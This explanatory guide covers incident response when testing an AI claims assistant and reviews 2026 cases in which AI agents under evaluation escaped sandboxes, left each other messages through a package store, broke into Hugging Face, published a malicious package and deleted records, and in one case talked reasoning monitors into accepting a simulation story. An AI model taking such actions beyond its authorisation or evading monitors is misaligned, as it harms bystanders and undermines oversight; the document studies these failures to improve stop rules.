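Human testers can stop when a colleague tells them to, but AI agents need a mechanism for stopping them. OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* is an early attempt to set rules for systems that carry out penetration tests by themselves, still at version 0.1.0 but with 173 requirements. It requires a pause that preserves the agent's state and a kill switch that saves a copy of the state as it shuts the agent down. Pausing is better for preserving evidence, but testers should use the kill switch if the agent is still acting on somebody else's system.

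The implementation guide in OWASP's repository describes a shutdown in two phases. Within five seconds, the agent stops taking new actions, although requests already under way may finish. Within sixty seconds, the platform cuts all connections. Sixty seconds is a long time if requests still under way are fetching strangers' files, so the insurer should also be able to block the test accounts' access to the connector directly. The standard requires the kill switch but only recommends awareness of systems that several customers share.

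The assistant keeps running after the red team stops its own agents. The crafted document may still be in the claims queue, where the assistant could open it again overnight. If the assistant has a memory, any instruction the testers planted there will remain. The testers should give the client a list of everything they planted, and the client should move those items out of the assistant's reach and keep copies.

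### What to record and keep

The testers should fill in the record that the rules of engagement require while they still remember what they saw, and add the time zone, the account and session, and who has seen the stranger's file. They should record the model and connector versions right away, because the developer of a hosted model may update it the next day.

The client's incident team will later treat this material as evidence. NIST's incident guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61, third revision; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), notes that not every incident needs a formal chain of custody, a record of who has held each piece of evidence and when. The connector fault probably does need one, because the insurer, the vendor and another firm may later disagree about what happened. The testers should also compute a hash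 of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. OWASP's standard for autonomous testing requires a hash for all evidence.

The testers should only need to keep the record's reference number, the request the model sent to the connector, and a screenshot with the personal details covered. The assistant's logs probably contain the full answer already. Even though the insurer shouldn't have this data, it should restrict access to the logs rather than delete the answer, and switch off any automatic deletion, at least until its lawyers have decided what to keep.

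OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) recommends putting logs, configurations and affected model files into storage that nobody can alter. If the model learns continuously, the team also needs a snapshot of it. OWASP adds that systems may store prompts in many places, and that keeping them for analysis can raise privacy concerns. Testers normally scrub their machines after each engagement, as PTES directs, but here they should wait until the incident team has what it needs.

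After that, the testers should leave the connector alone, however much they want to try once more to be sure.

### The call and the handover

A tester should phone the emergency contact within minutes, before anyone has confirmed the fault. Some firms confirm first. At CLS Labs, a small company that tests AI systems, the head of the engagement has four hours to confirm a critical finding, and the client hears about it within 24 hours. That may be acceptable for a prompt that gets round a model's refusals in a test system, but it is too slow for a connector that leaks strangers' files, because the client could disconnect it immediately and legal deadlines may already be running.

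On the call, the tester should say what appeared, when, in which account and through which component, and confirm that testing has stopped. They shouldn't name the stranger or guess who is to blame. If there are signs of an intruder, the call shouldn't go through any system the intruder may be monitoring. OWASP suggests having a second channel outside the organisation's own systems, such as Signal.

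From then on, the client's incident team is in charge and the testers are witnesses. Nelson and colleagues set out what the team should achieve, but the client has to write the hour-by-hour steps itself. They write that the details of incident response now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one fixed document to cover them.

The team first reviews the report to check that an incident has occurred, and estimates how severe and urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues use a US legal definition, under which an incident endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or violates the law or a security policy. An invented file probably doesn't count, but a file about another firm's customer does, because the insurer had no authority to expose it.

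Nelson and colleagues suggest appointing a lead for each incident. The lead should come from the client's side, since the testers may have caused the incident. The testers give the lead their notes and evidence, a list of the material they planted, and the accounts and network addresses they used. The team can use the addresses to separate the testers' activity from everyone else's. One tester should remain reachable overnight.

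OWASP rates an incident by scoring several kinds of impact from 1 to 4 and taking the highest score. A score of 4 for exposed data therefore makes the incident critical, even if the claims assistant is working perfectly. OWASP's sample targets for a critical incident are to begin containment within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and restore service within eight. The insurer can disconnect the connector in 15 minutes, but it can't remove the cause in four hours if the cause is in the vendor's code. For third-party components, a more realistic target would be a deadline for the vendor's security contact to respond.

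Before disconnecting anything, the team should check what depends on it, as OWASP also advises. The insurer's claims staff will need another way to get files. Nelson and colleagues suggest planning such measures by how long they will last, from emergency workarounds that the team removes within hours to permanent solutions. The staff could fetch files by hand today, use the connector with narrower permissions next week if the vendor can show that this is safe, and go back to normal once a fix is available.

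The team also has to find out how far the problem extends. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can miss an incident that is still running elsewhere. For a compromised model provider, OWASP recommends reassessing all outputs from the affected period. The insurer should do the same for the connector by searching the assistant's old answers for policy numbers that aren't the insurer's own. This would show whether the connector was already leaking before the test began, and whether a stranger's details have ended up in a letter to a claimant.

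### Agreeing what may resume

According to Nelson and colleagues, a team should remedy the root cause of an incident and verify the repair before it puts a system back into use. The connector therefore stays off until the vendor has corrected it or the parties have found a safe way to use it. The testers can return to other work much sooner, with a written note from whoever holds the authority to restart. It might read:

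> Testers may resume testing the assistant's instructions and its tone towards claimants at 18:00 on Tuesday. The connector will stay disconnected, and a dummy program that returns invented files will take its place. Automated agents will stay off. If any record appears without the test prefix, all testing stops again.

As with the original scope, the client should enforce these restrictions technically.

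### When the fault doesn't appear again

In conventional incident response, Microsoft explains, responders can reproduce a failure because the same input produces the same bad output. A model may respond differently when given the same prompt again, so one clean replay can't prove that a fix has worked or that the tester was mistaken.

Testers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing the connector without the model. The model's behavior varies, but the connector is ordinary software and may well give the same reply to the same request. If the logs contain the exact request that the model sent, the testers can adapt it to invented accounts and send it directly to a copy of the connector.

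If the logs don't have the request, or the copy answers it correctly, the testers need to repeat the whole attack in a copy that holds only invented customers and has no link to live records. The client, the testers and, if it provides the copy, the vendor should agree in advance on the document, the prompt, the versions, the number of attempts and what counts as a leak. They should keep the live system's randomness setting. A lower setting would make the results more consistent, but it could hide the fault.

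The number of attempts depends on how rare a fault testers want to detect. If each attempt triggers the fault with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail to trigger it is (1 − p)^n.

| How often an attempt triggers the fault | Chance that 14 attempts all come out clean | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 0.01% | 5 |
| 20% | 4% | 14 |
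| 10% | 23% | 29 |
| 5% | 49% | 59 |
| 1% | 87% | 299 |

Fourteen attempts is a sensible first batch for a fault that appeared early in the test. The testers can stop at the first leak if they only need to know whether the fault exists. If the vendor also wants to know how often it happens, the testers should finish the batch, which is harmless when the data is invented.

Fourteen clean attempts would be good evidence against a fault that appears one time in five, but almost no evidence against one that appears one time in a hundred. These estimates also assume that the attempts are independent and that the copy behaves like the original. But the developer may have updated the model overnight, or the connector may mix up customers only when two of them request a file at the same moment, which might never happen in a copy with little traffic. The original log is still evidence that the fault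 happened, so the testers should report it as "observed once, not reproduced in 14 attempts" and describe the conditions.

A leak in the copy is much stronger evidence because it shows that the fault exists in that version under those settings. It doesn't show how many of the vendor's customers use the same version and settings.

### The first 24 hours at the insurer

Suppose the vendor has agreed to the test and provided two accounts on its live service, both filled with invented claims. On Tuesday afternoon, the testers have one agent running.

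- **14:05** A tester submits a crafted claim through the first account, and the assistant's answer includes part of a medical invoice. The policy number lacks the test prefix. She stops reading.
- **14:07** She tells her colleagues, who stop work. One of them shuts down the agent, which was trying variations of the same document, and checks that it has no open connections.
- **14:10** She writes down the time, account, session, prompt and versions, takes a screenshot with the patient's details covered, and computes the hashes. She does not try again.
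- **14:15** She telephones the emergency contact, who answers.
- **14:25** The insurer disconnects the connector, moves the crafted document out of the claims queue and switches off automatic deletion of the logs. Claims staff start fetching files by hand.
- **15:00** The newly appointed incident lead finds that the policy number doesn't match any of the insurer's customers. She declares a critical incident and informs the lawyers and a senior manager.
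- **15:30** The lead telephones the vendor's security contact. She gives the time and the account, asks the vendor to preserve its own logs, and says that a written report will follow.
- **16:00** The testers hand over their notes, evidence, network addresses and list of planted documents. The incident team begins to search the assistant's old answers.
- **17:30** The search turns up another foreign policy number in an answer from nine days earlier, before the test began. An ordinary claim had triggered it. The team looks for any letter that used the answer and finds an unsent draft, which it locks.
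- **18:00** The head of information security signs the restart note. Two testers resume work on the assistant's tone, using the dummy connector.
- **20:00** Testing ends for the day. The agent stays off, because nobody would be watching it overnight. One tester and one member of the incident team remain on call.
- **09:00 on Wednesday** The vendor offers a copy of the connector with two invented customers. All three parties agree in writing on 14 attempts.
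- **11:30** All 14 attempts come out clean. The claims manager asks for the connector back.
- **12:00** The lead refuses. The logs show two leaks on the live service, and the trials can't rule out a rare fault. If one document in a hundred triggered it and the staff processed 400 documents a day, they would see about four strangers' files every day.
- **14:05** A day after the discovery, the connector is still off and most of the other testing is back on schedule. The vendor is comparing its logs for the two leaks, and has found that on both occasions another customer requested a file within the same second.

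## What do three cases from 2026 show about stopping and notifying?

The insurer's first day goes well mostly because the tester who sees a stranger's record knows what it means and stops. Three real cases from 2026 went less well. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after exploiting faults in a third company's software. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its models had also entered other organisations' systems. In October, the press reported that a startup, Cathedral, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through other vendors' software.

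OpenAI and Anthropic were evaluating their own models, and Cathedral was an outside researcher in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report faults. None of the three cases was a client engagement, so they are weak evidence about contracts between clients and testers, but much better evidence about who notices a problem, how long a stop takes, and when the people affected find out.

### OpenAI's early warnings

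The first case is the best documented, because OpenAI's technical report gives dates for most of the warnings and decisions. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol for some of it.

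The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an environment that should have no uncontrolled route to the internet. They still needed software packages, which they got through Artifactory, a package store from the vendor JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy. The agents got past the isolation by exploiting previously unknown faults in Artifactory. Artifactory was therefore the third-party component, OpenAI was both client and tester, and Hugging Face was a bystander.

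The first signs came during training. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to break into Artifactory to get online. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI does not explain what the team did about this, but cyber evaluations were still running a month later.

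On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory and using it to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

This decision mattered most. The responders had enough of the facts, but they treated the behaviour as something to note. That is easier to understand given that the run was meant to test whether models could hack. In such a test, hacking can look like success unless someone checks the target. By 27 June the agents were hacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and they had held administrator access to it since 26 June.

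The agents kept that access until their traffic overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. On 5 July responders investigated the outage and found accounts and programs that the agents had set up. The responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt the service with the known route blocked, reported the fault to JFrog on 6 July, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

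On-call responders had identified the message board more than a week earlier, but the incident response leaders still did not know about it or see why it mattered. So the restart went ahead without accounting for one of the most important facts about the incident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. Several guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

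Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face cut off the access on 13 July and announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time about odd activity inside its own network. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's store.

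On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this reply was when OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same break-in. OpenAI published the news on 21 July.

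Hugging Face did not learn who had attacked it until nine days after the agents entered its production systems, a week after it had removed them. OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, but almost all of the delay was the time it took to find out, which happened more or less by chance through a shared list of leaked credentials.

Shutting everything down took even longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym launches by 20 July and reported the research model's whole family shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. To stop a model, a company has to know everywhere it is running.

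### When JFrog and its customers found out

OpenAI reported the first fault to JFrog one day after its responders found that the agents had taken over Artifactory, and ten days after the agents first used that fault. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises OpenAI for reporting "responsibly and immediately", which is fair if the time is counted from the responders' discovery.

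An earlier fault had also let agents get online on 26 May. OpenAI mentions no report to JFrog before July, although its disclosure policy covers faults it discovers while using other companies' software internally. The team that saw the forbidden internet access in May may not have known that an Artifactory fault caused some of it.

By the time JFrog published its statement, it had already protected the customers whose Artifactory it hosts. Customers who run their own copy, as OpenAI did, had to wait for a release and install it. The dates for these customers come from JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* and its separate security advisories.

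| Fault | Agents used it from | Fix for self-hosted customers | Public advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one OpenAI reported on 6 July | 26 June | 15 July | 27 July |
| One that let agents take over the rebuilt Artifactory | 13 July | 27 July | 27 July |
| One that let agents tamper with stored software images | 9 July | 12 August | 12 August |

OpenAI identifies the third fault by its public number. The match for the first two is based on the companies' descriptions, which closely agree.

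JFrog released a fix nine days after the report, which is fast for software that customers install themselves. But it published the advisory 12 days after the fix, so until then a customer who checked JFrog's advisories would have found no reason to update quickly. The release notes for 15 July do warn of a possible "critical attack scenario" in some set-ups, but JFrog may have added that warning later.

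OpenAI gives no date for when JFrog heard about the remaining faults. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026), a copy of the public record for one of them, credits a finder at OpenAI and shows that JFrog reserved the number on 23 July. JFrog had probably received at least part of the second batch by then, though vendors can reserve numbers before they know what they will use them for.

JFrog overstated its fix on 27 July when it said that it had released one for all its customers. A customer who upgraded that day still had the third fault, which OpenAI's agents had used on 9 July, until 12 August. JFrog rated that fault as medium, so the remaining risk may have been modest.

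In an update of 5 August, JFrog says that OpenAI was fully patched "less than two days after the first security event", but no public release fits that timing. JFrog may have given OpenAI a private fix, or it may be counting the workaround of 6 July, when OpenAI removed a shared credential and blocked the vulnerable route. That workaround contained the agents for less than two days.

Customers also needed to know that the fault was in a product they used. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July described an unknown fault in a package proxy but did not name the product. On 28 July, Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the product had now been confirmed as Artifactory. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*, JFrog confirmed this a day before OpenAI did. For about six days, then, anyone who read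 the news knew that AI agents had broken out through a package proxy, but Artifactory's customers could only guess that it was the one they used.

The people who maintain these systems then had to keep patching them. JFrog issued seven releases with security fixes on one branch of Artifactory between 15 July and 28 August. The last release corrected a critical fault. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned in September that attackers were exploiting it. Nothing published connects that fault to OpenAI's agents, but customers who had installed only the July fix were still exposed to it.

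### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was still pausing some model work in late August while it re-examined its safety practices.

The most useful of OpenAI's planned changes makes pausing the default response to a severe alert. Automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and the goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

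This would have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the responders knew the alert was real and would have had to pause. It would also have helped on 19 July, when a pause half an hour after the 12:03 alert would have come two hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets.

OpenAI is also writing down which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised contact between agents. It plans to settle who may pause an activity, isolate a system, coordinate notices to affected outsiders and approve a restart. Rules of engagement cover the same questions for a commissioned test, and it's striking that a leading AI company hadn't fully settled them for its own tests.

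OpenAI is still building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, as well as tools to find and halt every run of a given type. It says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is easier to catch an incident the company has already studied than a new one.

### Anthropic and Irregular

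Anthropic had no alert of its own and began searching its records because of OpenAI's announcement, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet.

It found three incidents, all in test environments from the same partner, a security company called Irregular. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, there was a live connection that neither knew about.

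In the most serious incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security firm. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

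The dates of the response are these:

- **Thursday 23 July** Anthropic starts the review, finds transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet, and stops all cyber evaluations the same day.
- **Friday 24 July** It has identified all three incidents.
- **Monday 27 July** It notifies Irregular and the three organisations.
- **Thursday 30 July** It publishes its report, while it is still trying to reach one of the three.

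Anthropic set an excellent example by halting every cyber evaluation over possible incidents, before confirming any, and it lost only some testing time. OpenAI's on-call staff had far stronger evidence on 27 June but let the run continue.

The notices were slower. Anthropic knew on Friday that its models had taken working credentials from real companies, and it told those companies on Monday. The earliest of these incidents was in April, so the weekend was a small part of the total delay. But if the companies had been told on Friday, they could have changed their passwords that evening. An earlier call to Irregular might also have helped any other customers using the same environment.

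The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and neither had contacted Anthropic. This is perhaps the case's most useful fact for anyone planning a test, because it shows that a tester can't assume the owner of a system they have entered will complain, and that quite possibly nobody will raise the problem if the tester doesn't.

### What the first report missed

In September Anthropic published a second account. In August, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators, it had found a set that the first search missed. These transcripts revealed one more incident, which dated from January 2026, and the model in that case was an early Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious. The wider search found no further cases as severe as the first four.

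So the real delay was about half a year, and the first count was wrong. Anthropic attributes the error to the amount of material and its wish to publish quickly. Risking such an error to publish sooner seems reasonable if the publisher admits in the first report that it may be incomplete, and Anthropic did say in its report that it would update the post if any details changed. By September it had notified everyone affected.

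Anthropic also expanded its account of the damage. In July it wrote that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A company that received only the first description might have checked for a leak but not for missing data.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, on the view that the models believed everything they encountered was part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that Claude's statements about its beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what the model believed. Its experiments suggested that the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. This is a good reason for a first notice to state what happened, when, and to whose systems, and leave the explanation for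 later.

The research model in the third incident stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the re-runs, so the good outcome may have been luck. In the January incident, the model reportedly broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, which suggests that nobody had given it a workable way to give up. Anthropic has not yet studied that incident in depth.

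Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's case for being in a simulation was so persuasive that the monitors accepted it. Live monitors that block actions caught these behaviours reliably. A stop condition for an agent should therefore depend on what the agent does, such as contacting an address outside the agreed range, and never on the agent's own account of whether that matters.

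Anthropic has since set requirements partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards. It has also signed an eight-week agreement, which the two sides can extend, for an outside investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. An outside review on those terms is more useful than a second internal one, because preparing for METR's investigation turned up the fourth incident.

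Closing the internet connection solves only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions there.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Former members of DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk was associated with, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. The fullest account of its test of Anthropic is *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), in which the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) relays reporting by the Washington Post. The Post had seen a draft of Cathedral's report.

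According to that draft, Cathedral ran AI agents under Anthropic's bug bounty and within 12 hours found a way in through a set of faults in business software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. This case is the closest to the insurer's because the faults were in third-party components and other customers of the same vendors were presumably exposed to them.

The two companies agree on the outline and on little else.

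| Question | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it take? | Under 12 hours | Several days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software came first |
| What did the agents reach? | Meeting notes, salary and job-offer details, Slack messages about advanced models | Limited parts of sales, HR and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records; no customer conversations, code or model weights |
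| Did Cathedral keep to the rules? | It followed good research practice and kept access to the minimum | It did not fully follow the bounty's rules or disclose everything it had done |
| How serious was it? | A wake-up call for American companies | Real, but Cathedral exaggerated what it meant for national security |

The answers about time are compatible, because Cathedral may be counting from when it turned to the other vendors' software. The answers about access are mostly compatible too. Salary details are kept in HR systems, and Anthropic's list of what the agents did not reach doesn't include Slack messages between its staff.

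The dispute about the rules is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic has not said which rule it means, at least in the press accounts, and either company could settle much of the dispute by releasing an activity log. Both also have a reason to promote their own version, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic has a reputation to defend.

Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought outside applications that connect to a company's systems are a problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. His assessment seems about right. An intruder who can read salaries and internal messages has done real damage even if the models are safe, and could use what they learn to plan another attack.

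Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. It informed federal officials and has found no sign that anyone else used the faults. It also disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it.

The vendors must have known about the fault, since they confirmed the fix. Which company told them, and when, is not public. The vendors' names are not public either, so their other customers can't tell from the news whether they were at risk. Those customers depend on the vendors to have told them directly.

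### The three cases side by side

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | Cathedral and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of test | A laboratory's evaluation of its own models | A laboratory's evaluation of its own models, in a partner's environment | Outside research under a bug bounty |
| Other parties' systems | JFrog's Artifactory, Hugging Face | Irregular's test environment, several outside organisations | Business software from unnamed vendors |
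| First warning | Late May, then an alert on 27 June | OpenAI's announcement of 21 July; the first incident was in January | Anthropic's monitoring, before Cathedral's report |
| Stop | Short pause from 5 to 7 July; final stop began on 19 July | 23 July, before any incident was certain | Anthropic cut off access the same day |
| Notices | JFrog on 6 July, Hugging Face on 20 July | Irregular and three organisations on 27 July, though one did not respond at first | Anthropic, federal officials and the vendors, on dates not made public |
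| Publication | 21 July, full technical report in August | 30 July, second report in September | Press reports in late October |

### Which failures would the usual rules have prevented?

The clearest case is OpenAI's decision of 27 June. The usual rule for a system outside the agreed scope is to halt all testing, which would have ended the run two weeks before anyone entered Hugging Face.

The rule is less certain to have prevented the break-in altogether, because OpenAI did stop in early July but restarted too soon. It had closed the route it knew about, which is all the usual restart condition requires, but the agents found other routes within about a day. Waiting for JFrog's fix on 15 July would not have been enough either, because JFrog did not correct the other faults until 27 July and 12 August.

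For capable agents, the restart condition probably has to be stricter. The client should assume that the component has more faults of the same kind, and restart only when no single fault in it can let the agents escape. OpenAI took this approach on 20 July, when it began removing Artifactory completely from the research environment. The insurer does much the same when it replaces the connector with a dummy program.

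The usual rules also don't cover training. The agents that escaped on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board existed, and OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the habit of using such channels. Unlike a human tester, a model can pick up a bad habit through training while an evaluation is stopped. A laboratory that stops an evaluation should ask what the model has learned in the meantime and whether to stop the training as well.

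In Anthropic's case, better preparation would have helped more than any stop condition. Applying the PTES ownership check to the fictional company's name would have turned up the real website, and trying to open an outside page from the test machine would have revealed its internet connection. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. TechSpot quotes Anthropic describing the incidents as a "failure of operational security", which is accurate for these lapses in preparation.

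Stop conditions alone would have achieved little there, because nobody was monitoring the runs. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so even a daily check could have caught some of them. A condition such as "the agent contacts an outside system" needs to trigger an alarm that someone will respond to.

The rules on emergency contacts are of limited help with bystanders, because a client can list the connector vendor's telephone number before the test but not that of a company it does not expect to attack. A coordinator such as CERT/CC might have been able to reach the third organisation when Anthropic could not. Testers who run autonomous agents should probably choose a coordinator in advance.

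Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether Cathedral followed the ordinary rule about stopping at sensitive data. Cathedral's account implies that it did. If Anthropic's complaint is accurate, following the rule would have limited the exposure, and a complete log would have prevented the argument about it. An agent that has seen one salary can prove its finding without reading Slack. In either case, Anthropic could not give permission on the vendors' behalf through its bounty, and it is not known whether Cathedral asked them.

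Earlier notice would also have helped uninvolved customers who ran their own copies of Artifactory. If OpenAI's responders had stopped on 27 June and looked closely at Artifactory, they might have found the first fault then and reported it the next day. JFrog took nine days to fix it. At that speed, these customers could have had the fix by about 7 July, eight days sooner than they did.

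## How can testers tell whether the fault is the vendor's, the client's or both?

By Wednesday afternoon the insurer has recorded two leaks and 14 attempts without one. Both times a file leaked, another of the vendor's customers had requested a file within the same second. This points towards the vendor, but it could be a coincidence. If half of all ordinary requests on a busy service overlap with another customer's in this way, both leaks would do so by chance a quarter of the time. The vendor should check how common these overlaps are and, more importantly, whether the leaked file was the one the other customer had requested.

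Who has to act depends on where the fault lies. If the connector mixes up its customers, only the vendor can fix it, and every other customer is at risk until then. If the insurer gave the connector access to the wrong folder, the insurer can fix the fault itself in minutes and has to tell the folder's owners.

The insurer was still right to telephone the vendor on Tuesday, before it knew.

### A procedure for placing the fault

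Experiments can show which parts contribute to a leak, but not which of them is at fault. For example, switching off the assistant would stop the leak, but that doesn't mean the assistant is at fault. To assign blame, the parties also need the component's documentation, the contract and some idea of what a reasonable customer would expect.

The testers should first compare the installed version with the vendor's current release, and search the vendor's advisories and the CVE catalogue, a public list that gives each known vulnerability a number. If a later version already fixes the fault, the vendor already knows about it and the client needs to install the update. The testers should then list every setting that differs from the default and who changed it.

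Testers should also find out whether anyone still maintains the component. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned connectors because these appear in the agents' training data, and that nobody is patching the connectors' serious flaws. The fault in such a connector is the vendor's, but the client has to replace it.

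The next step, where the vendor permits it, is to reproduce the fault in a clean copy of the same version, with default settings and invented data. A leak there rules out the client's settings as the cause. Reproduction matters most when an AI agent found the fault by reading code. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser analysed more than 19,000 public code repositories for connectors and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities AI identified were exploitable. A leak that a tester has seen is much better evidence than a suspicious line of code, and a client that forwards an agent's raw output will waste a lot of its vendor's time.

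A clean result is weaker evidence, because the copy may lack the condition that triggers the fault. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) describes such a fault in a connector that lets AI assistants run commands in a customer's cloud account. Customers can add a security policy that blocks certain commands. If the data for enforcing the policy failed to load at startup, the connector ran without checking any request against the policy until somebody restarted the connector. A tester with a fresh copy that started properly would have seen nothing wrong.

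After that, the testers change one layer at a time. For the claims assistant there are three suspects:

- the model, which the testers can replace with a script that sends the same request
- the insurer's settings, which they can swap for the defaults
- simultaneous requests from another customer, which they can add or leave out

Each of the three suspected causes is either present or absent, so there are eight combinations. Testers who try the clean copy and then add only one cause at a time cover four of these, and would miss a fault that needs two causes at once. If they also try all three together and then remove only one at a time, they cover the other four. Each combination needs enough attempts to catch a rare fault.

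Test conditions should resemble real use. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which concerns AI companies that find many faults, advises against assigning CVE numbers to faults that an attacker can reach only in unsupported or unrealistic set-ups.

Last, testers look for the same fault in other products. If a second connector built on the same library leaks in the same way, the library is the more likely cause. Testers can do this by reading public code and advisories, without attacking anything.

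### Three possible results at the insurer

Suppose the vendor's copy now makes two invented customers request files at the same moment, thousands of times over.

If the copy leaks on default settings with a script in place of the model, the connector is at fault, regardless of what the insurer did.

In another, the copy never leaks, and the simultaneous requests turn out to be a coincidence. The live connector's logs show that it returned exactly the file the assistant requested, from a folder the insurer had connected. The folder belongs to a broker who works for several insurers, and an administrator had given the connector access to all of it.

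Fault is hard to assign when a leak appears only with an option called "fast retrieval" turned on. The option keeps recent files in memory that customers share. The vendor's manual describes it as a way to save time and doesn't mention the sharing. The insurer turned it on during a busy month without asking anyone, and its assistant never checks that a returned file belongs to the claim it is handling.

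| Result | What the trials show | Who repairs what | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector fault | A leak on default settings, without the model | The vendor corrects the connector | The vendor and its other customers |
| Client misconfiguration | No leak in the copy; the live connector had permission to read the file | The insurer narrows the connector's access | The broker, and the insurer whose file it was |
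| Both | A leak only with fast retrieval on | The insurer switches the option off and adds a check; the vendor separates the memory | The vendor, and every customer that uses the option |

In the last case, the vendor may well reply that the insurer chose the setting. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, offer a fair way to judge that reply. Under these rules, insecure default settings should generally count as vulnerabilities, especially if their effect is surprising or poorly documented, but a well-documented or commonly understood change made by an authorised user should not. The insurer changed a default, but the vendor hadn't documented the risk, so the insurer's choice doesn't excuse the vendor.

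Pluto Security's *How We Made a GitLab MCP Server Hand Us Its Own Access* describes two faults in a real connector. Each gives an attacker the connector's access token for GitLab, a service that stores source code. An attacker can exploit the first in the default set-up for Docker, a common way to package software, so that fault is clearly the vendor's. An attacker can exploit the second only if the customer has switched on an option that lets a request choose which server the connector talks to. Few customers who did so would expect the connector to send its token to any server a stranger named, so the second fault also seems to be mainly the vendor's, unless the documentation warned them.

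### Prompt injection

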